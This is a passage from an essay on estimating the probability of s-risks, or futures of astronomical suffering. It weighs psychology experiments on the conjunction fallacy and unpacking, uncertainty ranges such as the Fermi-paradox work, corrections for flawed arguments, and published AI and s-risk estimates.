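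S-risk scenarios often include this kind of motive. Few people would expect an AI to simulate the evolution of alien species. The idea becomes easier to believe if they hear that the AI wants to know what rivals it might meet, and they may then judge this scenario more likely than the broader claim that some AI will run simulations containing suffering.

But the Istanbul result has another possible explanation. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky points out that each group saw only one version of the question, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". This also means that no individual forecaster contradicted themselves. Perhaps the mention of Poland reminded the second group of a real danger, and they sensibly gave a higher estimate. In that case, the group that heard no story estimated too low. The experiment shows that the two averages are inconsistent,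 but not which one was wrong. Critics can therefore cite it as evidence that stories inflate estimates, and defenders can cite it as evidence that forecasters underrate outcomes when they haven't thought of how those outcomes could happen.

Tversky and Kahneman also warn that they designed their problems to produce errors. The error rates therefore don't measure how often people reason this badly in ordinary life.

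### Counting cases instead of estimating probabilities

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputes how much these results show about human judgement. He argues that many of the supposed biases can be "made to disappear" by asking about frequencies instead of probabilities, according to Collins in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*.

Tversky and Kahneman had already found something similar. They asked students about a health survey of men in British Columbia. Many students gave a higher estimate for the men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all the men who had had a heart attack. The error became much rarer when the researchers changed the question.

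| What the students estimated | Number of students | Share who made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages of the men surveyed | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, including the percentage over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, including the number over 55 | 360 | 11% |

Tversky and Kahneman explain this by suggesting that picturing 100 individual men makes it easy to see that one group is part of the other. Gigerenzer's side puts more weight on language, since "probable" can mean "believable" in everyday English and "and" has several uses. Other psychologists tested the language explanation by offering people bets and using statements that could only mean both things were true. People made the error as often as under the usual instructions, so misunderstood words can't be the whole explanation.

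Collins sympathizes with Gigerenzer's research programme but not with his wish to discredit the earlier findings. Under either explanation, counting cases helps when estimating an s-risk. Counting is harder here than in the survey, which covered many men, because civilization has only one future. A forecaster can picture 1,000 civilizations like ours and ask how many settle space, and how many of those build minds that can suffer. This makes it obvious that the second group can't be larger than the first, but both numbers are still guesses.

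### Lists with branches missing or added

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people used one for a car that wouldn't start. Experienced mechanics estimated how many of 100 imagined cases belonged to each of seven main branches, including a weak battery, faulty ignition, vandalism and "all other problems".

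Another group of mechanics saw the same tree with three branches removed. Their figure for "all other problems" rose only half as much as it should have to include the cases from the missing branches. People who weren't mechanics overlooked even more. People also gave the same causes more weight when the tree showed them as two branches instead of one.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, traced the effect partly to availability, meaning that people don't think of causes they can't see on the page. They also traced it to ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs to. If that isn't clear, a mechanic may count the cause under a remaining branch, so it isn't missing from the total.

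Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account of such results. They suggest that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Listing the cases an event includes, which they call unpacking, raises its judged probability. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes". Unpacking the alternative to an event makes the event itself seem less likely.

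This theory predicts both errors in the s-risk dispute. A defender who replaces "an s-risk happens" with seven routes has unpacked the event, which should raise people's estimates of its probability. A critic who lists five ways the chain could break has unpacked the opposite outcome, "no s-risk happens", which should lower those estimates. However, the experiments described here unpack events into alternative ways they could happen, and none splits a single route into successive steps. The experimental evidence for the multiple-stage fallacy is therefore less direct than the evidence for its reverse.

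Doctors are also susceptible. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list, but on the long list it and the three added diagnoses got a total of 69%. The average probability for gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

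That experiment can't show which list gave the better answer. Another one by the same team comes closer. They asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of only one of these outcomes:

- He dies in hospital (14% on average).
- He leaves hospital but dies within a year (26%).
- He lives for between one and ten years (55%).
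- He lives for more than ten years (69%).

Only one of the four outcomes can happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the physicians' average estimates add up to 164%. All four groups also gave higher figures than the frequencies in the medical literature. The physicians overestimated the probability of whichever outcome the researchers specified.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports much the same result for political experts. When they worked through detailed scenarios for a country's future, the probabilities they assigned rose to a total of more than 100%. The experts who were most open to unfamiliar possibilities inflated their estimates the most. This should worry people who study s-risks, because their work requires taking strange scenarios seriously.

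A list can change decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the same facts about a woman with a fever and a headache, and asked whether they would order a brain scan. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% said yes, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four other possibilities.

### Does breaking a question into parts improve forecasts?

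Many decision-making methods rely on the idea that people can judge small questions better than large ones. In the 1960s and 1970s, several research teams, including Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), reported that breaking a judgement into parts improved it.

The health-survey results also partly support decomposition. Students who first estimated how many men were over 55 made fewer mistakes when estimating how many were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Their estimates were more consistent, but consistent estimates can still be wrong about how many men in British Columbia have heart attacks.

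People's estimates of the parts are also often inconsistent with each other. In other experiments, participants considered pairs of one-off events and estimated the probability of each event, of both, of at least one, and of one given the other. Their answers broke the rules of probability in systematic ways. Multiplying such estimates gives a precise-looking product, but the result may depend on which of the inconsistent estimates are used.

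Tversky and Kahneman conclude that breaking a problem into parts and calculating gives some protection against bias but can't eliminate intuitive judgment, except in cases like random sampling. The amount of protection probably depends on feedback. Forecasters who predict next year's wars find out whether they were right, but nobody has learned how an s-risk forecast turned out, so we don't know whether breaking the question into parts makes those forecasts better.

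### Which way the errors push estimates of s-risks

The likely error depends on how someone arrived at their estimate.

| How someone reaches the estimate | Likely error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judges one detailed s-risk story as a whole | Too high | Tversky and Kahneman's studies of floods and motives |
| Judges the whole category without thinking of particular routes | Too low | Bar-Hillel's bets, Fischhoff and colleagues' missing branches |
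| Gives each of many routes its own probability and adds them up | Too high | The physicians' 164% in Redelmeier and colleagues |
| Considers many ways in which an s-risk could fail to happen | Too low | Tversky and Koehler on unpacking the alternative |

So newcomers who dismiss s-risks in a sentence are probably underestimating their likelihood, if the experiments apply to such newcomers at all. People who have spent years writing scenarios are more at risk of overestimating it, while a critic who has carefully listed twelve obstacles is more likely to underestimate it.

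The same biases can affect hopes for a good future. Tversky and Kahneman note that thinking in scenarios leads people to overestimate the chance that a plan succeeds, which needs a series of likely steps, and underestimate the chance that it fails, which can happen in many unlikely ways. Someone who trusts five safeguards because each is likely to work may overestimate the chance that all five will. This helps the defender only if the failure of any one safeguard would be enough to cause an s-risk. If any one safeguard could prevent the s-risk, only one of the five has to work, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one will.

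None of these biases is large enough by itself to explain why a critic says one in a million and a defender says 1%. Those estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. The two groups in Istanbul differed by a factor of about 3.4, and the longer list of diagnoses roughly halved the estimate for gastroenteritis. It would take more than thirteen halvings to get from 1% to one in a million. Biases can accumulate over a long chain, but two people this far apart almost certainly also disagree about the world, for example about whether machines can suffer.

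Some of the findings also transfer poorly to the far future. The physicians' four figures added up to 164%, which showed that they had made a mistake. S-risk routes can overlap, so their separate probabilities can correctly add up to more than 100%, and a total that high wouldn't show that a defender had inflated them. The mechanics knew a great deal about cars, and the correct probabilities for the bets can be calculated, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how civilizations treat digital minds. Participants in these studies also answered short questions, whereas people who write about s-risks can spend months checking each other's arguments. This should remove simple contradictions, although it might also make the scenarios more vivid to them.

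Lists might distort estimates of s-risks more than they distort medical estimates, for two reasons. First, Bilgin and Brenner (2008) reported that unpacking affects judgements about the distant future more than judgements about the near future, although no experiment of this kind can follow forecasts for centuries to check them. Second, Tversky and Koehler found that totals are more inflated when the evidence fits the hypotheses people are judging. Rapid progress in AI fits nearly every route that involves digital minds, so a forecaster could respond to it by raising the estimates for all of those routes, even where one would make another less likely.

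### Are unprecedented events underestimated?

In his talk on s-risks, Daniel uses psychology to answer people who find the idea absurd. He says that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily they can recall an example. Unprecedented events have no examples to recall, so he concludes that people systematically underestimate how likely such events are unless they are careful.

The first part is well supported. In *Judged frequency of lethal events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occur. Even among equally common causes, people overestimated some and underestimated others. The researchers traced this to how often people encountered each cause and how easily they could remember or imagine it. Telling participants to avoid these biases didn't help.

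But the same study makes Daniel's conclusion doubtful. People can imagine things that have never happened, and an imagined example can substitute for a remembered one. A listener who had never thought about digital suffering may underestimate its likelihood before hearing Daniel's *Black Mirror* story and overestimate it afterwards. Lichtenstein and colleagues also found that people generally overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Those causes all had precedents, so the finding doesn't directly refute Daniel, but it is evidence against assuming that people always underrate what they seldom see.

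Unfamiliarity can also lower estimates. Macchi and colleagues (1999) asked some people how probable it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and asked others about the reverse. The two averages added up to less than 100%. People may be reluctant to give a high probability to anything they know little about. If so, they could underrate both the claim that an s-risk will happen and the claim that none will.

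History can't easily support the general rule either, because we remember the unprecedented events that surprised people, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, and forget most of the predictions of unprecedented events that never happened. To test Daniel's claim properly, researchers would need to take a list of possible events that people drew up in advance, with probabilities, and count how many happened. Until then, his argument is a good reason not to trust an immediate feeling that s-risks are absurd, but not a reason to raise a considered estimate.

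### Checks for an estimate

The experiments suggest some ways to catch these errors:

- Estimate the whole before the parts, and write the figure down. The Stanford doctors gave different probabilities after seeing a longer list, so a first estimate shows how far the list has moved you. If the two figures differ by a factor of ten, look for the step or route responsible before deciding which to believe.
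- Vary the number of steps and routes. Merge five steps into two, or split one route into three. The total shouldn't change, but people gave the same car faults more weight when they appeared as two branches. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the first version should estimate the second, because Carlsmith got the same answer twice partly by keeping his own numbers consistent.
- Estimate the complement, the probability that no s-risk happens, and describe it in as much detail as the s-risk. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 medical students about a patient's chances in hospital, one half gave survival 78% and the other half gave death 21%, which adds up to almost exactly 100%. With only two outcomes and no list on either side, the inflation disappeared.
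- Count imagined civilizations instead of multiplying percentages, and include the number that complete each step. In the health survey, counting people and estimating both groups cut the error rate from 65% to 11%.
- Remove the motive and the colourful details from a scenario and estimate what is left. If the bare outcome seems less likely than the full story, at least one of the two figures is wrong.

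## Allowing for uncertainty and for error in the argument

Even an estimate that passes these checks rests on probabilities that nobody knows well. Two forecasters may both give a step 50%, one because it looks like a coin toss, the other because she thinks it is either nearly certain or nearly impossible and can't tell which. This difference doesn't affect the odds of a single step, but it can affect the odds of a chain of steps.

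### Ranges instead of single numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that a chain has five steps, and each is equally likely to have a "true" probability of 10% or 90%. True probability here means the one a forecaster would give after learning much more about the subject, for example after scientists had worked out which physical systems can suffer. If the five values are unrelated, there are 32 equally likely combinations.

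| Steps at 90% | Number of combinations | Probability of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 59% |
| 4 | 5 | 6.6% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.73% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.081% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.009% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.001% |

The average over all 32 combinations is 3.1%, the same as multiplying five 50% chances. But 26 of the combinations fall below that, and 16 are below 0.1%. The single combination with every step at 90% accounts for 59% of the average.

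Now suppose the five values always match, with either all at 90% or all at 10%. Their product is then either 59% or 0.001%, which averages to 29.5%. Uncertainty shared across the steps therefore raises the mean, while independent uncertainty leaves the mean unchanged and makes the typical case much lower.

The steps towards an s-risk are in between. Whether a computer can suffer has little to do with whether a probe can survive the trip to another star. But whether powerful agents permit suffering and whether they let it continue both depend on how much those agents care, so these two steps are much more closely related. If two of the five steps match and the other three are unrelated, the mean is 5.1%.

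A link can also work in the opposite direction. If one step is at 90% exactly when another is at 10%, the probability of both is 9%, compared with 25% if they were unrelated. A critic who thinks that only peaceful, careful civilizations manage to settle space is proposing such a link.

Someone who has estimated the probability of each step given the earlier ones has already allowed for these links, so raising the result because of them would count them twice.

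Replacing a single number with a range also leaves the mean unchanged only if that number was a mean. People often have a typical value in mind instead. A forecaster who says "1%, give or take a factor of ten" might consider 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally likely, and the average of those is 3.7%. In a chain of five independent steps like this, the mean is almost 700 times the product of the five 1% figures. For small probabilities, using ranges that reflect the forecaster's uncertainty can therefore raise the estimate considerably. For a step at 95%, it can lower the estimate, because the probability can rise by at most five percentage points but can fall much further.

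### The Fermi paradox

The best-known use of ranges is in estimating the number of detectable alien civilizations in our galaxy. The Drake equation calculates this number by multiplying seven factors, including the share of suitable planets on which life arises and the number of years a civilization remains detectable. Many people have used a best guess for each factor, got a large number, and wondered why we see no sign of other civilizations.

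Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each uncertain factor. In their toy model, the chance that a star has a civilization is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it is empty is roughly 4 in 10⁴⁴. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

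The expected number of civilizations is 100 in both versions, but the spread differs. In many draws, a few factors are close enough to zero to leave the galaxy empty. The median is only about nine civilizations, and a smaller number of draws with very crowded galaxies keep the average at 100.

In their full model, Sandberg and colleagues gave each factor a range to match what scientists know. The mean number of civilizations was 27 million and the median was 0.32. They put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. When they instead drew each factor at random from published estimates, those chances were 30% and 10%. So we shouldn't be very surprised to see no sign of other civilizations, and we don't need to suppose that every civilization destroys itself to explain it.

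The full model's result depends mostly on one factor, the rate at which life begins. Nobody knows how easily that happens, so Sandberg and colleagues gave the rate a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even with every other factor set to the most optimistic published value, they get a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, which they consider a sign that the result is robust. A chemist who thinks life starts easily on any suitable planet would use a much narrower range, and most of the effect would disappear. Wider ranges also tend to favour an empty galaxy, because a fraction can't exceed 100% but can be arbitrarily close to zero. The main model also treats the factors as independent, although Sandberg and colleagues checked two possible links, including life spreading from planet to planet, and found that they made only a modest difference.

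A critic can't simply apply the same treatment to s-risks, because the two questions have different forms. The Fermi paradox concerns whether *at least one* of 100 billion stars has a civilization, and the same unknown factors apply to every star, so the stars are like a very long list of routes whose chances rise and fall together. A chain of steps towards one outcome is a single event, and its probability is the mean of the distribution.

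The method therefore matters more for the defender's list of routes than for the critic's chain. Suppose the twenty routes in the earlier example, instead of having a 5% chance each, are equally likely to all have a 0.5% chance or all have a 9.5% chance. The average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one occurs drops from 64% to 48%.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's 2022 entry in a prize competition for essays, applied the same method to the danger that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. Bates, who has a background in health economics and posts online as Froolow, adapted Carlsmith's chain of six conditional steps to start from the assumption that somebody builds AGI. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk estimated the probability of each step. A computer then picked one person's answer for the first step, another's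 for the second and so on, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times.

About half of the simulated chains gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% gave 50% or more. Bates summarized the set as 1.6%, far below the 18.7% from multiplying the average answers. In a chain, one very low figure makes the product low, and even a 100% elsewhere can't raise it. High and low guesses therefore don't cancel out, though the essay argues that people intuitively expect them to.

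That mechanism is real, and the table of 32 combinations also shows it. The 1.6% is harder to defend. It is a geometric mean of odds, which gives very low results far more influence than an ordinary average does. To calculate it, you convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds together, take the nth root, where n is the number of probabilities, and convert the result back to a probability.

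In *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum discussion of the essay, commenters quickly noticed the problem. One pointed out that the simulations included a 7.6% chance of a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.66% to the total, so the total can't be 1.6%. The ordinary average of the simulations was 9.65%. Another commenter predicted that this should match the product of the ordinary average answers for each step, since drawing each step independently can't change the mean. Bates calculated that product and got 9.74%. The small gap is probably due to some missing answers.

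Bates had borrowed an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if tails. The average is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none. A commenter replied that this reasoning works for counting aliens but not for probabilities. If God flips a coin to decide whether our risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, then our risk is 18%.

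The other main objection is that one person's figures for different steps tend to be high or low together, and combining one person's first answer with a stranger's second loses this correlation. Bates concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". The survey shows some sign of correlation, since three of the 42 people put three or more of the six steps below 10%, which would be surprising if low answers were scattered at random. The result also depends heavily on extreme answers, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7% when Bates removed them.

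One commenter thought the choice of model had biased the survey's result from the start, because a chain of six steps invites the multiple-stage fallacy. The commenter guessed that a survey built around many routes to disaster would be just as wrong in the other direction. Bates answered that Carlsmith's was the only published model with numbers for each step, and that people who prefer another structure should publish one.

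### Mean or median?

The mean is the right summary for deciding whether to act. A commenter on Bates's essay gives an example. You can press a button that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, and your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The mean is 25%, so pressing the button earns you $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, which would make it look like a losing bet.

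Bates's own analogy supports the same conclusion. An estate agent tells you that houses in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that an electrician called Smith wired some of them so badly that they have a 50% chance, while the others have a 1% chance. For the average to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses. The median house has a 1% risk, but an insurer who based everyone's premiums on that figure would soon go bankrupt.

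Bates uses the story to make a different and good point, that how much there is to gain from research depends on the spread of possible risks, which the mean doesn't show. You would pay to find out who did your wiring because you'd want to sell one kind of house and could relax in the other.

But the spread has to reflect uncertainty about a definite fact. You can describe a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball as an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, or as an even chance of 1% or 19%, without changing the odds of drawing it. The wiring is useful because it is a fact you can check. For s-risks, a similar fact is whether computation alone can produce suffering. Research might reveal the answer, which would greatly change the risk.

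Combining estimates from people who disagree is a separate problem. Several commenters consider the geometric mean of odds a reasonable default for this. One suggested using it to combine experts' estimates for each step, then taking the ordinary mean over the remaining uncertainty.

A critic could be right that the probability of an s-risk would most likely turn out to be tiny if we knew more, but that wouldn't make the risk tiny now. In the example with 32 combinations, the typical answer is well under 1%, but the figure to use is the mean, 3.1%. The critic would do better to challenge the combination that supplies most of this mean, in which all five steps are at 90%. If there is a reason to rule that combination out, the mean falls steeply.

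### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ranges allow for uncertainty about the numbers in a chain. The chain could also be the wrong chain, with an unnecessary step, a missing link or a slip in the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the probability of the disaster *if the argument is sound*. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the full probability is:

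P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a critic multiplies the probabilities of a chain of steps and gets a one in a million chance of an s-risk. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance the argument is flawed, and that the risk is 1% if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a million to the total probability. The case where it is flawed adds 1% of 1%, or one in ten thousand. The total is therefore about one in ten thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Adding more steps until the chain gives one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

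| Chance that the chain is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

The correction matters only for very low estimates. If the chain had given 3%, the same allowance for error would barely change that estimate.

Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made a mistake of theory when he used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, as nobody yet knew that radioactive decay warms the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had the right theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb produced 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a mistake of calculation, because one piece of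 software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The paper's main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven put the risk from a hypothetical form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each of its roughly 30 steps had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at a conference, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, though hardly anyone can be that sure of having made no mistake.

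The Brookhaven safety case turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions haven't destroyed the Earth or the Moon, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flawed argument's conclusion was true in this case. A critic of s-risks can fairly cite this to show that a flaw in an argument for safety doesn't mean there is danger.

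Independent arguments can also make a low estimate more reliable. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider gave three separate reasons, each of which would matter only if the earlier ones failed. Suppose a critic has two independent arguments against s-risks, each with a 1% chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in ten thousand. If the risk is 1% in that case, the total is about two in a million. The two arguments might be a chain of unlikely steps and a general argument that powerful agents will prevent suffering. But both depend on what future agents will want, so a mistake about that could undermine both.

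### Where does the 1% come from?

The example used 1% twice, but the two figures have very different support. There is some evidence for the first, the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were watched as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Forecasts about the far future are surely less reliable than that. Carlsmith and his reviewers disagreed about AI by a factor of more than 20, so some of them must have been badly wrong. A 1% chance of error is therefore a low estimate, which favors the critic.

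The second figure, the risk if the chain is flawed, has no comparable support. Ord and colleagues admit that for the collider "we really have very little idea" what it should be. If a defender sets it at 1%, that choice largely determines the final estimate.

David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this sort of reasoning the nontrivial probability gambit. He is writing about longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a top priority, which relies on strong claims, such as that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. When he argues that such a claim is implausible and lacks evidence, he says, defenders often don't dispute either point. They reply that the claim should be given at least a 1% chance of being true, and that 1% is enough when the stakes are so enormous.

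Thorstad thinks anyone can invent such scenarios. In his "time of carols", everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols forever. In another scenario, which is an s-risk, a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings for a very long time. He would readily give the carols less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰. He argues that low probabilities are normal for specific claims about the distant future because most of these claims exclude each other. For example, among a thousand incompatible scenarios, at most a hundred can each have a chance of 1% or more.

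He adds that each time a defender falls back on a 1% probability, the expected value drops by a factor of 100. Someone who does this for the facts, the decision theory and the ethics has reduced it by a factor of a million.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of Thorstad's targets, replied that 1% was only an illustration. He argued that high stakes can't be dismissed just because the case for them is "inconclusive", since even a modest chance of enormous stakes is important. Dismissing them requires showing that the chance is vanishingly small. He also finds the carols far less credible than the claim Thorstad was attacking.

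Yetter-Chappell and Thorstad are each right about a different part of the s-risk dispute. Yetter-Chappell's point applies to a critic who says only that defenders haven't proved their case, because premise 4 is the claim that the probability is negligible, and that needs an argument too. Thorstad's applies to a defender who finds a possible flaw in the critic's chain and immediately assumes a probability of 1%. If the chain fails, we go back to the probability we had reason to accept without it, which is close to zero for the dictator named Carol. The historical definition of an s-risk covers an enormous variety of futures, so the argument from incompatible scenarios doesn't give us the same reason to think an s-risk is improbable, nor does it give us a figure.

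The same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. If any argument might be flawed, then so might one that makes a wonderful future look extremely unlikely, and the probability of that future should also go up. So should the probability that a well-meant attempt to prevent an s-risk causes one. Ord and colleagues face a similar problem when they ask whether their argument forbids dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel. A defender who relies on possible error therefore still needs some reason to think an s-risk more likely in one case than in the other, and a mechanism such as careless use of digital workers is a better reason than a bare 1%.

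Critics can't simply use the same formula to argue that the risk is negligible, though. Allowing a 1% chance that some unknown safeguard prevents every s-risk only cuts an estimate of 3% to 2.97%. To bring a moderate estimate down to one in a million, critics would have to be nearly certain that the safeguard exists.

### Do imprecise probabilities help?

Demanding proper evidence for every figure would make many decisions impossible. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large trials to draw on when they warned against the launch. Risk managers often have to use rough, disputed probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to use a rough figure, but it doesn't make the figure more reliable. The *Challenger* engineers also had more to go on, since they could examine an existing shuttle.

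Some philosophers would refuse to give a single probability. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* gives Adam Elga's example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems unfounded, so one might say "between 10% and 80%". DiGiovanni defends such ranges, arguing that picking a single number means favouring some considerations over others for no reason, or at best a very weak one.

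For the critic's chain, this means replacing the second 1% with a range. If the chain is flawed, the risk might be anywhere from one in a million to 1%. The total is then between one in a million and one in ten thousand. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting either end alone. It removes the convenient minimum that Thorstad complains about, and it stops the critic from presenting one in a million as the answer.

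The drawback of using a range is that it may not settle what to do. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* defends a rule called maximality, under which one option beats another only if it does better on every probability you consider acceptable. Suppose a project is worth its cost only if the risk is above one in 100,000. The range includes probabilities above and below that threshold, so neither funding the project nor refusing to fund it beats the other, and the choice has to rest on other reasons.

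Ranges can also lead people to turn down a guaranteed profit. Someone who thinks the chance of toothpaste is between 10% and 80% may refuse a bet that wins $30 if the next object is toothpaste and loses $20 if it isn't, because they would expect to lose money if the chance were 10%. They may then refuse a second bet that wins $30 if the object isn't toothpaste and loses $20 if it is, because they would expect to lose money if the chance were 80%. Taking both bets would have guaranteed them $10.

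## Checking the result against precedents and published estimates

Every estimate so far has come from a chain of steps or a list of routes. Rechecking the arithmetic may not reveal a missing step or route, so it helps to compare the result with evidence that doesn't depend on the chain or list. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues for such comparisons in its *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014).

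A sequence thinker answers a question by building a single model, making a best guess for each part and accepting the result. A cluster thinker looks at the question from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the track record of similar plans, and weighs their conclusions against each other. More robust perspectives get more weight, where robustness is roughly the chance that better information would leave the conclusion unchanged.

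In GiveWell's example, a donor chooses between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might make space colonization more likely. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then cuts the space charity's figure by 95% because the calculation is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organization, by 80% because experts prefer the vaccines, and by 95% because such charities have a weaker record. Together, these cuts divide the figure by 8,000, but it is still higher than the vaccine charity's because the number of possible future lives is so large. A cluster thinker knows the same facts but chooses the vaccines, because they don't let one speculative calculation outweigh everything else.

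Karnofsky values sequence thinking for discovering new ideas and exposing assumptions, but he thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions. One reason is that a single wrong probability in a long chain can make the final estimate far too high or too low. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten conditions that together support signing up for cryonics and gave each a probability of 50–80%. Their product is between 0.1% and 11%. If one of the probabilities should have been one in 100,000, the correct product is at most about one in 750,000.

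An overlooked obstacle, as in this example, would make an s-risk less likely, which seems to help the critic. The critic's model is also a chain, though, and its result would be too low if it overlooked a route to an s-risk. Karnofsky also limits how much speculative probabilities influence a decision, whatever their size, rather than treating them as very low. Someone could follow his advice and give s-risks only modest attention without accepting premise 4, that their probability is negligible.

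He adds that the stranger an argument's practical implications are, the more robust its support has to be. This counts against s-risks, which few people worry about. But conventional opinion has a poor record on the treatment of powerless beings. Many societies considered slavery normal for centuries, so in this area an idea's strangeness is weaker evidence against it than usual.

### Published estimates

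Few people have published a figure for s-risks, and those who have were estimating different things. In a 2017 online discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than existential risks, such as human extinction. Another participant had suggested that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than an existential risk without being a million times less likely.

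He gave no calculation, and he may have had only the worst s-risks in mind. He thought that even people who care only about suffering should focus on "optimized suffering", roughly, suffering that an agent produces as efficiently as it can. He thought few of the scenarios under discussion, apart from conflict, were likely to lead to that.

To turn Christiano's ratio into a probability, we need an estimate of existential risk. A May 2020 version of Michael Aird's *Database of existential risk estimates* lists estimates of existential catastrophe from AI that run from 0.05% (James Fodor, who considered only one way it could happen) to 50% (Buck Shlegeris), with Toby Ord at about 10%. Dividing these by 100 gives five in a million, 0.5% and 0.1%, all above one in a million. Christiano said in 2019 that the risk of failing to align AI lowered the expected value of the future by about 10%, but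 he called his numbers "very made up".

80,000 Hours considers at least some future suffering very likely, and says there could be vastly more than Earth has ever seen, which would meet the historical definition. But it guesses that futures worse than extinction have a "very low" probability, "much lower" than that of extinction. It adds that this is hard to know because fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on reducing s-risks.

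In the same year as Christiano's guess, Daniel claimed that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI. He distinguished this from Pascal's wager by saying that one can use scientific theories and everyday knowledge to build a probability distribution over possible futures, but his talk doesn't include one. He also argued that anyone who worries about extinction from AI but not about s-risks has the burden of proof, though this argument doesn't include a probability either.

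Daniel could be right about s-risks as a whole while Christiano and DiGiovanni are right about the most extreme ones. Daniel's claim covers any severe suffering that meets the historical definition, even if nobody optimizes for it. DiGiovanni says only that the *worst* s-risks seem much less likely than extinction.

Brian Tomasik, one of the first people to write about the subject, gives a much higher figure. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, last updated in 2019), he estimates about a 70% chance that space settlement would cause more suffering than it prevents, not counting happiness. His main reason is that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilization that captured more could run far more computation. Total suffering would rise unless very little of that computation involved suffering.

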